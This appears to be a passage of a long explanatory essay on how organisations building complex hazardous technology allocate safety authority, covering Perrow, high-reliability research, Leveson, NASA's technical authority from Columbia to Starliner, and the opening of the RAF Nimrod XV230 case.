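# How organisations developing fast-changing, complex technology structure safety decisions

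## Who decides what is safe: the terms and the basic difficulty

An organisation that develops hazardous technology must decide who may judge whether something is safe enough to build, test, release or keep in use. It does this through reporting lines, sign-offs, review boards and powers to refuse. Sociologists and engineers have studied such arrangements for decades, mostly by working backwards from accidents. NASA, British military aviation, Boeing, the driverless-car company Waymo and the artificial intelligence developers OpenAI and Anthropic have each divided these powers differently, and some changed the division after people died. All of them work on technology too complex for any one person to understand fully, and some change it faster than they can rewrite their rules.

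A *safety decision* is any decision that accepts, reduces or refuses a risk of serious harm. Approving a test flight is one, and so is granting an exception to a rule about test flights.

### One release and five roles

A hypothetical company flies delivery drones over towns. Its engineers have written new flight software that lands the drones faster in gusty wind, and the company wants to send it to the whole fleet on Monday. A company rule requires 500 hours of test flying in strong wind before any change to the landing software goes out, but the team has only 430 because the weather has been calm.

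The test engineers supply the evidence: flight logs and a note on two landings in which the drone drifted sideways. A reviewer from outside the software team challenges that evidence and asks whether the two landings were bad luck or a pattern. A release manager decides. Once the software is in use, an operations controller watching the fleet can stop it. If a drone comes down on somebody, the chief executive answers to the regulator and the courts. One person can hold several of these roles, and in a small firm often does. The combination to worry about is a decider whose bonus depends on the software being released on Monday.

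If only the chief executive or a single board can approve fleet-wide releases, each release is a *central decision*. If the software team can send a release out on its own judgement, it is a *distributed decision*, meaning that the people or managers closest to the work make it. Most companies mix the two and don't require a board's approval for small changes, such as the colour of a warning light.

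*Delegated authority* lies between these. A senior person gives a named person or unit the power to make decisions within stated limits, and can take that power back. Suppose the chief executive has authorised the release manager to approve any update that does not change the landing software. Monday's update does change it, so the release manager has to refer the decision to someone more senior.

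A separate problem is who decides whether the product can be released without the missing 70 hours. *Line management*, the chain of managers responsible for delivering the product on time and within budget, has a strong incentive to judge 430 hours sufficient. Some organisations therefore give control of the rule to a *technical authority*, a person or body outside line management that owns the technical requirements and rules on exceptions to them. Formal permission to release at 430 hours would be a *waiver*. Waivers are routine in some programmes. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the Space Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, and just over 4,000 components in the categories where a failure could mean losing the vehicle. With that many waivers, the person who grants them influences the standard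 applied in practice at least as much as the person who wrote the rule.

If nobody in the line can overrule the technical authority's refusal of the waiver, the technical authority holds a *veto*, the power to block a decision that others support. The operations controller has *stop authority*, the power to halt work already under way without first getting agreement. When she sees several drones drifting on Monday afternoon, she grounds the fleet and explains herself afterwards. A veto is useless if the release never reaches the person who holds it, while stop authority depends on its holder noticing that something is wrong.

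Even after testing, some chance remains that a drone will hurt someone. *Risk acceptance* is a named person's recorded decision to go ahead despite the risk that remains after safeguards. Without the name and the record, five people can each contribute to a release without any of them deciding to accept its risk.

Organisations often blur the distinction between delegating a task and delegating the power to accept risk. The chief executive can ask the release manager to run the wind trials, collect the reviews and write a summary, but keep the decision herself. Or she can tell him that his approval is final. The manager holds the power to accept risk if he may approve a release that the chief executive would have refused. She is then accountable for having chosen him and set his limits.

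In practice, the first kind of delegation can turn into the second without anyone intending it. An executive who signs forty releases a week cannot study them, so she signs what the summary recommends. The engineer who wrote the summary has in effect accepted the risk, without the title, stated limits or record that would come with formal authority. The opposite also happens, when a manager formally has full authority but her superiors reopen every hard choice.

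Sending every decision to the chief executive would not avoid these troubles, because each extra approval takes time and the chief executive knows less about drifting landings than the people who watched them. Leaving every decision with the team would not avoid them either, because the team may not know that another group is changing the drones' batteries in the same week.

### Perrow's dilemma

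The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some technologies this trade-off has no good solution. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. He wrote that *the system caused the accident, not the operators*, a line that the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) cites as typical of him.

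The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail, whether design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings. Engineers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally, however, two or more small failures interact in a way no designer foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the people on duty. Perrow called systems prone to such interactions *interactively complex*. An assembly line is not interactively complex, because a breakdown in the middle does not combine in unexpected ways with one near the end.

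His second property is *tight coupling*. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can follow what happens when part of it gives way. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both properties. Perrow held that such systems will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent one. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

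Three Mile Island shows what Perrow had in mind. Four failures came together within thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review*, a commentary on his work written for a university course. Emergency pumps started, but they were blocked by valves left closed since maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. A relief valve then stuck open, but its light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made things worse.

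Perrow concluded that tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast, the right response allows little variation, and only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Interactive complexity calls for local control, because only the people working directly with the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, but the habits that suit one interfere with the other. Perrow found that designers and managers tended to resolve the conflict by centralising too much, though he granted that a fast central response had advantages. He saw no clear solution except redesigning the technology, which would make it much less efficient, and he thought society should abandon some systems.

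The drone company faces a small version of this problem. Monday's update reaches every drone at once, so a fault in it will appear over many towns within minutes. Someone who can see the whole fleet has to be able to withdraw the update. But the first sign of trouble may be an unusual noise from one rotor, and a technician in a car park may be the only person who recognises it as unusual.

Perrow's argument is in some respects weaker than its fame suggests. *Accidents, Normal* concludes that the most notorious disasters of the following years (the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill) were not accidents of Perrow's kind, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Three Mile Island also supports only part of the case for local control. The operators on shift were as close to the work as anyone could be, and they misread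 what was happening. The person whose insight saved the rest of the core arrived about two hours after the accident began. Being near the equipment gives people a better chance of understanding a surprise but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Perrow was writing about control rooms, where people may have only minutes to decide. Before a release there are usually days, so a central decider has time to telephone the technician in the car park, and the main difficulty is getting the right information to the person who decides. Once the product is running everywhere at once, Perrow's dilemma applies in full again.

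### The reply from the aircraft carriers

A group of American researchers answered that some organisations already manage to be both central and local. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts published a study of US Navy aircraft carriers in 1987, and the organisational psychologist Karl Weick published an essay on culture as a source of reliability the same year. The group later studied air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams too. They called the organisations they studied *high-reliability organisations*. For Roberts, an organisation qualified if it had avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have occurred.

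An aircraft carrier runs on the Navy's chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Dulac and colleagues take this example from a later study by La Porte and Paula Consolini, along with the rule that anyone who spots a problem is responsible for it until it is solved or someone who can solve it takes over. Crew members also check one another a great deal. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which catches landing aircraft, and the officer who runs the flight deck oversees them.

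Weick explained how this could work. The organisation trains its members so thoroughly, and gives them so many shared stories and rehearsals, that a person acting alone in an emergency will respond much as the centre would have wished. Stories and simulations also help because an organisation of this sort cannot safely learn by trial and error. In a crisis, authority can then move to whoever has the relevant knowledge, while the formal chain of command stays in place. On this account, the centre can do most of its work beforehand, through training and fixed rules, and leave decisions during the emergency to the people on deck, whereas Perrow had assumed that central and local control must compete at the same moment.

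The high-reliability account is attractive, but the evidence for it is harder to judge. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory to examine accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that such a record can settle the matter, because a long list of near misses with no detonation might show either that the operators were lucky or that the defences worked well.

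### Leveson's objection to both

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent much of her career arguing that both sides misdescribed the problem. She and her colleagues say that Perrow sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling and expected accident rates to follow, but they do not. His chart places commercial aviation among the dangerous systems, yet its accident rate is remarkably low, while mining ranks fairly low on the chart and has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred the properties of some systems partly from how often they failed.

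The deeper mistake, in their view, was to treat coupling as fixed when engineers choose it. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow was right that backups add complexity, but he considered almost no other safeguards. Designers can also remove a hazard or separate the parts that would spread it. This reduces the conflict between central and local control, because a local decision no longer affects everyone else.

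Leveson and colleagues argue that the high-reliability researchers studied special cases. The researchers picked organisations with good records and attributed those records to the practices they found, without checking whether organisations with bad records had the same practices. They watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when bad weather was reason enough to cancel flying and few other goals competed with safety. The technology also barely changed. La Porte and Consolini, two of the researchers, wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which few developers of new technology could claim.

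The sailor who can abort a landing can decide in one direction only, towards a state that is almost always safe because there is seldom other traffic around a carrier. Breaking off a landing at a busy airport is also a sensible local choice, but some pilots who did so have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The pilot cannot see that danger and the air traffic controller may not either, so whoever lays out the runways and procedures has to deal with it. The drone controller's options differ in a similar way. Refusing Monday's release leaves every drone running the old software, which is safe as far as anyone knows. Grounding the fleet in mid-air is less clearly safe, because the drones have to land wherever they happen to be.

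Leveson generalises this criticism in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She argues that engineers have long treated accidents as chains of failures and should treat safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a committee or a program, works from a model of the system's current state, takes actions, and corrects the model using feedback. Losses can occur even when every component works as designed, if the controller's model is wrong or nobody enforces the limits that keep the system out of danger. Risk therefore depends on how well the controls enforce those limits. She counts diffuse responsibility and authority, and a lack of corporate oversight, among the causes of the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, where spreading decisions out had left too little control over the whole system.

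In a companion paper, *Safety-III*, Leveson accepts that operators have to adapt to events nobody planned for, and she does not conclude that the centre should decide everything. She argues that the system must enable operators to recognise a hazard, give them accurate information early enough to use, and leave them some action that will help. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the operators were well trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement and their instruments stopped working. On this view, stop authority granted in a policy document is of little use if the company provides no live data and no means of halting the work.

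Leveson has also become more critical of high-reliability practice. She writes that organisations which followed its principles "religiously" have been involved in some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years, and cites the inquiries into Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But she does not say how many organisations followed the same principles without a disaster, so her claim has the same selection flaw that she and her colleagues found in the carrier studies. Her own method has not yet had much independent testing either. She says in the 2026 article that scientific evaluations of the new tools are only beginning.

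Her narrower point about the carriers seems right. Local authority worked there under three conditions: the crew had a safe state to retreat to, their decisions had few side effects on anyone else, and they understood the technology. An organisation can give out stop authority freely when those conditions hold. Otherwise, it has to decide at a higher level what local people may do, and then make sure they can do it.

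### Three questions for every case

The formal chart only partly shows which safety decisions an organisation makes centrally and which it leaves to the people close to the work. One also has to find out who grants the waivers, whether the people with a veto see decisions in time to use it, and whether the person who signs for a risk could realistically have refused.

Some organisations have attempted *sweeping restructuring*, changing reporting lines, bodies and powers in one programme. Others have preferred *incremental reform*, changing one rule, role or procedure at a time and adjusting after seeing the result. Either approach can do harm. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. According to the analysis that Dulac and colleagues summarise, one contributing cause was that the government had closed its water-testing laboratory and let private companies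 take over without requiring them to report contamination to the ministries responsible. The change removed information that others needed to make decisions. Such damage is easy to miss for a long time because organisations measure performance over the short term and observe safety only indirectly, over the long term, as Marais (2005) points out in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*. The savings from a reorganisation can appear within a year, long before its effect on accidents.

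The high-reliability studies help least in judging whether a safety structure has kept pace with the technology, because the organisations they examined used technology that changed slowly. When Leveson and her colleagues wrote in 2009, air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in about seventy-five. Their crews could train for a decade on procedures that would still apply at the end. A company that rewrites its drones' landing software every month cannot train people this way, and its 500-hour rule may have been written for a drone it no longer flies.

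## NASA: an independent technical authority after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 as it returned from orbit, killing its seven astronauts. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Shuttles had shed foam on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its *Report Volume I* (2003), concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. NASA responded by taking control of technical rules away from the people who ran the flights, and it has tried two versions of that arrangement.

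### Schedule, cost and waivers in the same hands

The manager of the Space Shuttle Program had to deliver flights on schedule and within budget, but also controlled the technical requirements for the vehicle and could waive them. When a part fell short of its specification, the manager decided whether to fly it anyway and would have to explain any delay. When the report came out, the aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

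NASA employed safety staff to challenge such decisions, but many of them got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to watch. People had noticed this long before 2003. After a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside committee that still reports on NASA every year. Congress also made NASA set up separate safety offices, but the programmes they supervised kept control over their funding.

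The Challenger explosion in 1986 led to a second attempt. The Rogers Commission, which investigated it, wanted a headquarters safety office with its own workforce and direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office within months and abolished the post of Chief Engineer in the process. The head of the new office never received that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on programmes and field centres for funding. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990 and recommended paying for all safety staff centrally. NASA had still not done so by Columbia's final flight.

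In 1996, NASA began handing much of the Shuttle's day-to-day work to a single contractor, which would oversee production and safety while NASA monitored the work through reviews and statistics. The agency gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections, and experienced engineers moved to other jobs. According to Warwick, the Shuttle's budget and workforce fell by 40% over the decade. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the new contract that November and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk.

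When the board began its work, NASA officials told it that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found little sign of this authority in practice. Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis and had said little in the meetings where managers discussed foam.

The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who studied the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit, had good leadership and the right expertise, but a vague charter and little direct contact with the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions. The engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was that somebody had to prove it was safe.

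The board also judged NASA against the high-reliability ideal of working both centrally and locally. It thought highly of NASA's methods for letting specialists solve problems during flights, but they worked less well when the specialists gave an answer the programme did not want.

### An owner for the rules

A task force on contracting out Shuttle work had already proposed a remedy in 2002. Before each launch, NASA and the operating contractor certified that the shuttle was ready. The task force wanted to add an independent safety body, so that any one of the three could stop a launch, and compared the arrangement to three keys that all had to turn. The board considered this imperfect because a body that acts at the end of the process sees only what the earlier stages pass on, but it agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations or intervene during a flight.

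The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them, and would look for hazards throughout the life of the vehicle. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would also verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide "what is and is not an anomalous event".

Whoever defines what counts as an anomaly decides which problems have to be investigated. After a large piece of foam came off during a launch in October 2002, managers chose not to classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly. If they had, they would have had to resolve the problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. Columbia flew three months later. An authority that ruled only on waivers might never have seen the foam problem, because nobody would have needed to request a waiver.

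The board wanted the authority to get its funding directly from headquarters and to have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to command the Shuttle's safety staff directly, a change the Rogers Commission had sought seventeen years before. NASA had to carry out 15 of the board's 29 recommendations before it could fly again, but it needed only a detailed plan for the technical authority by then.

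### The Navy's two models

The board had looked for organisations with a better record on comparable hazards, and two of the three it chose belonged to the US Navy.

Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear power plants in the Navy's ships from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it up from the late 1940s, and its director now normally serves for eight years, much longer than most military postings. Its leaders encourage staff to voice minority opinions and report bad news. If nobody disagrees, managers are expected to supply the criticism themselves. Naval Reactors also trained its staff on the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident.

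The Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) began after the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not resurface. SUBSAFE therefore covers only the parts that keep water out and the parts that let a flooded submarine recover.

The programme splits three jobs that the Shuttle manager had largely combined. A programme manager controls money and schedule. A technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the programme manager may choose only from those, for example by picking the cheapest. A separate safety and quality office checks that the finished work complies. Waivers are rare, unlike on the Shuttle.

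The Navy counts sixteen submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since then, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. SUBSAFE cannot account for the whole difference, because some of the earlier losses were primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s, and submarines improved in many ways after 1963. Still, no certified submarine has sunk in more than sixty years, and few safety structures have a comparable record. NASA could copy SUBSAFE's separation of powers more easily than its narrow purpose, because protecting a submarine from flooding takes far fewer requirements than protecting a spacecraft from everything that can destroy it.

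### Warrant holders and trusted agents

NASA called its first version the Independent Technical Authority. The Chief Engineer, a post the agency had revived since 1986, held this authority. No single person could rule on every requirement for every spacecraft, so the Chief Engineer delegated the authority through written warrants to named senior engineers, called *technical warrant holders*. Some warrants covered a whole system, such as the Shuttle, and others covered an engineering discipline.

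The warrant holders had their own budgets and reported outside the programmes, but they relied on *trusted agents* for most of their information. These were engineers who worked on the projects and also carried out tasks for the warrant holders.

Suppose a Shuttle team wanted to fly with a seal that did not meet its specification. Under this design, a trusted agent would gather the tests and analysis, and the warrant holder responsible for the requirement would grant or refuse the waiver. The programme manager could argue for the waiver but not sign it, and any dispute would go to the Chief Engineer. An engineer who thought the seal was dangerous could take that concern to someone other than a manager with a launch date to meet.

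### The MIT risk analysis

Leveson and her group at MIT were already studying NASA when the new authority started work. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) argued that the safeguards added after Challenger had gradually worn away, until the same pressures contributed to the loss of Columbia. They warned that restructuring an organisation can reduce risk for a while, but that people tend to undo the change if their shared values stay the same. NASA then asked the group to help plan an assessment of the new authority. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) described the resulting work in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*.

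They first defined the danger the authority was meant to control as poor engineering and management decisions leading to an accident. From this they derived four requirements. Safety had to come first in technical decisions. Highly qualified people had to make those decisions, with broad participation from the workforce. The decisions had to rely on credible people and on safety analysis throughout a system's life. Finally, NASA had to give people a way to voice technical concerns and have them resolved.

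Next they mapped who in the human spaceflight programme was responsible for what, added the new authority, and traced each requirement to the people who would have to carry it out. They found that nobody held some duties and that others overlapped. They then used the map to check each part of the organisation for four kinds of failure. The authority might approve something unsafe. It might refuse something safe, and lose support by being too cautious. It might take so long that its decisions no longer mattered. It might make good decisions that had little effect on how engineers built or operated the vehicle. This produced a list of 250 risks.

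That was too many to monitor, so the team turned to *system dynamics*, which simulates how quantities such as workload, budget and confidence raise or lower one another over time. Their first sketch of the Columbia accident had only a few feedback loops. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Success also made people complacent, and managers cut safety work. Because accidents rarely follow such cuts quickly, the cuts seemed harmless and managers made more. The team concluded that a programme needs the closest inspection when it seems to be doing best.

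A fuller version of the model simulated the effect of contracting work out. At first, risk hardly changed as contractors took on more, so managers would have had no reason to stop. Risk rose steeply once NASA could no longer combine and check the contractors' work.

For the technical authority, the team linked nine smaller models:

- overall risk
- money and priority given to safety
- the skills and number of safety staff
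- the ageing and maintenance of the shuttles
- launch rate
- the quality of safety work
- learning from incidents
- managers' impression of success
- the authority itself, including its workload, prestige and power

They tested each part of the simulation alone before connecting the parts. Then they ran the whole simulation 200 times, randomly varying the settings for the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

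In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority succeeded. Its credibility rose quickly, stayed high for a long period and then slipped because people began to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere, but risk stayed low for most of the simulated period. In the remaining runs, the authority also started strongly but had too few resources, too little support or too few staff to keep going. Its credibility fell past the point of recovery, and accidents became frequent. Managers then put money back into safety, but by that time the warrant holders had lost too much standing to use it. Swamped with problems, they issued many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

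Dulac and colleagues traced part of this collapse to workload. When more incidents need investigation, trusted agents at first work faster and keep up. As the backlog grows, they cut corners, so their fixes are worse and lead to more incidents, which add to the backlog. The team took this as a reason to distribute technical decisions more widely. A central authority that handles every problem itself can become less safe as problems increase.

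The trusted agents were also a weak point because NASA had protected the warrant holders from schedule and budget pressure but not the agents who supplied their information. A warrant holder could refuse any waiver, but the analysis behind the refusal might come from an engineer whose project manager wanted the waiver granted.

The team also looked for early signs of decline. A growing number of waivers, the obvious sign, became noticeable in the simulation only once risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents awaiting investigation gave an earlier signal, provided people were still reporting incidents. The most promising sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, because staff in any large organisation know which jobs carry prestige, and the good ones stop applying when a job loses it.

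The simulation's numbers deserve much less weight than its mechanisms. The three-quarters figure is the share of settings that led to success in the model, not the probability that NASA would succeed. The team based this part of the model on NASA's implementation plan and the team's own experience of the agency. In one sample run, the first serious accident under a successful authority came after about seventy years (month 850), whereas the real shuttles flew for thirty. An earlier trial represented the authority by assuming better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff, so the fall in risk is unsurprising. The Chief Engineer's Office, which ran the authority, also paid for part of the research. But the account of how an authority can keep its formal powers and lose its influence does not depend on these numbers, and NASA could check it against its own staffing and backlog.

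Others doubted at the time that NASA had changed enough. The agency had set up a Return to Flight Task Group to judge whether it had met the board's conditions for flying again. Seven of the group's members, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, wrote in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (2005) that the item-by-item assessments might give an impression of accomplishment that did not reflect the whole effort. One of the seven, Susan Helms, chaired the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel when it examined Starliner twenty years later.

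### Three authorities in place of one

NASA later dropped the separate corps of warrant holders. It now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. Engineering authority passes from the NASA Administrator to the Chief Engineer, then to the directors of the field centres, and then to the senior engineers assigned to each project. This returned authority to the organisations that employ most of NASA's engineers. It brought authority closer to the work and spread it among more people, in line with the MIT team's warning about bottlenecks. It also gave more authority to centre directors, who want their centres to win and keep projects.

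NASA kept the main principle of the first version. The people who exercise technical authority do not depend on the project for funding, and a project manager cannot waive a requirement that one of them owns.

Under NASA's 2021 programme management rules, a programme manager can formally accept a serious risk to people only after two groups agree. The technical authorities must concur, on technical grounds, that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will face it, or an official who speaks for them, must consent. The manager remains accountable, but the astronauts have a say that people on the ground beneath the drones in the previous section would not have.

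Anyone on a project who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or register a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write up the facts and their positions and take them to the next level of management, and if necessary as far as the Administrator. A technical authority that refuses to concur uses the same route, so it can stop a project manager from proceeding, but the Administrator can overrule it. This veto is weaker than the board's language suggested, but it does force a senior person to make the decision openly.

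### Starliner in 2024

The structure faced a hard test in June 2024, when Boeing's new Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station. NASA had hired SpaceX and Boeing to fly its astronauts there. As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed, leaving it unable to move forward. Wilmore briefly could not fully control it. Engineers recovered four thrusters and the capsule docked. Teams then spent the summer arguing about whether it could bring the crew home. NASA decided in August that it should return empty, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

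An independent team that NASA chartered in February 2025 finished its investigation that November. NASA published the 312-page report on 19 February 2026 and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Nobody was hurt, but the category covers any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage, as well as the losses of two shuttles.

Jared Isaacman, the NASA Administrator, said that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership and had less to do with hardware. The Space Review's *We failed them* gives a detailed account of the findings. The investigators named three root causes:

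- NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the programme, which left it without enough data and knowledge of the spacecraft
- Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, which led to thrusters operating outside the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them
- a culture in NASA's commercial crew programme that wanted two successful providers, and accepted more risk to get them

NASA made the serious decision before launch, when it accepted the risk of flying a crew on Starliner without resolving the thruster problem. Thrusters had failed on both earlier flights, which carried no crew, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat. The investigators concluded that NASA had misjudged how severe the danger was. If NASA followed its own rules, the technical authorities concurred with the decision. Their independence from the programme's budget would not have helped them much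 if the heat data they needed did not exist.

The programme was also under sustained schedule pressure. Over the five years before the crewed flight, it spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. A team preparing for a launch seldom has time to question old assumptions.

During the Starliner flight, people did not know who was deciding. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers, who described meetings with no published agenda. Everybody felt obliged to attend each one in case it settled how the crew would return. People shouted, and technical teams said they had too little time to study the data. Some felt they had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Columbia's engineers had faced the same reversal in 2003.

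Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, explained how this confusion arose (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). He said that Boeing and the commercial crew programme were signalling that the crew would return on Starliner, while other parts of NASA disagreed. He thought NASA should have assumed from the start that the crew would come home on another spacecraft unless engineers could show that the failures would not recur. Instead, many people thought their task was to find a way to approve Starliner.

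He and his colleagues blamed much of the trouble on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a "high visibility close call" after the docking. Either label would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. The agency had used the close-call label after Starliner's first flight in 2019, which carried no crew. Without either label, Precourt said, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide.

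To prevent this, the Columbia board had proposed that an independent authority decide what counts as an anomaly. In 2024 NASA had technical authorities with separate funding and the right to refuse concurrence, but no independent body had made the ruling that would have taken the investigation away from the programme. The programme therefore directed the work for two months, and a formal veto over the return decision could not make up for that.

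The structure worked slowly and badly that summer, but it led to a cautious decision. NASA entities outside the programme did not give way, and the crew did not fly home in the capsule the programme had expected them to use. Another thruster failed on the empty return flight. The investigators wrote that a crew would have died if the one remaining thruster for that axis of control had also failed.

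The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel initially commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission in its annual report, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. A year later, it called the failure to declare a mishap a "diffusion of safety accountability", in a passage quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA Faces Structural and Budgetary Challenges in Low Earth Orbit*. The panel asked NASA to rewrite its rules so that any event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft would clearly require a prompt mishap declaration.

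### Oversight of spacecraft that NASA does not own

NASA had bought Starliner flights under a fixed-price contract modelled on buying a service. Boeing designed and owned the capsule, and NASA saw less of the engineering than it had with the Shuttle. This arrangement may suit a proven vehicle, but Starliner was still in development. According to SpaceQ, the panel thought this kind of contract confused people about their roles and discouraged NASA from asserting its responsibility for the crew. In the MIT simulation, risk rose sharply once NASA could no longer check its contractors' work, and the first root cause of the Starliner failures is much like this loss of oversight.

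The panel's report for 2025, published six days after the Starliner findings, listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) gives the panel's four principles for it: independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and lasting commitment from leaders. The first was the Columbia board's main concern. The other three address whether an independent authority can keep its influence, the question the MIT team asked in 2005.

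Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" for Starliner but gave few details when he presented the findings. In his response to the panel, he told NASA's press office that the agency would reconsider when to build, buy or hire a spacecraft and turn some contractor posts into civil service jobs. He said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the causes of the failures. In June 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, even the next uncrewed flight might be a year away.

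Meanwhile, NASA was losing people who could exercise technical authority. During 2025 it encouraged staff to leave or retire early and restricted hiring. SpaceQ reports a projected workforce of about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. In the MIT team's simulation, the technical authority failed in the runs where it lacked resources, support and staff, even though its formal powers stayed the same.

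## British military aviation: reorganisation as a cause of the Nimrod loss and as its remedy

The Royal Air Force (RAF) lost Nimrod XV230 to a mid-air fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry put much of the blame on earlier reorganisations, which the Ministry of Defence had carried out partly to save money. The ministry later separated aviation safety regulation from the organisations that bought and flew its aircraft, much as NASA had taken control of technical rules away from its programmes.

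The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 had just refuelled in flight from a tanker aircraft. Some fuel escaped, most likely when a tank overflowed, and reached a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines through a bay at the root of the right wing. The bay had no fire detectors or extinguishers. Enemy forces near the crash site cut short the examination of the wreckage, but a team had taken photographs and recovered the recording equipment, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

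The RAF had flown Nimrods with both the hot pipe and the refuelling equipment for more than twenty years. In December 2007, the Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a London barrister, to examine the wider reasons for the loss. In October 2009, he published *The Nimrod Review*, subtitled "A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities".

### How reorganisation weakened particular decisions

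Haddon-Cave dated the decline from 1998, when the government reviewed its armed forces and began merging the bodies that supported them. The ministry combined the logistics organisations of the army, navy and air force, and told the new body to cut its costs by 20%. In 2007 it merged that body with the one that bought equipment. Managers had to redesign their own organisations and find the savings while they kept ageing aircraft flying.

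One change affected decisions about spending money on safety problems. The RAF had organised much of its engineering by function, so specialists worked across several aircraft types and reported to more senior engineers. The ministry moved to project teams, each responsible for one type of aircraft. The leader of the Nimrod team had to control costs, keep enough aircraft available and keep them airworthy (fit to fly safely). When these aims conflicted, he could now decide between them himself, as the Shuttle manager could at NASA, and his superiors measured his savings more readily than his attention to airworthiness.

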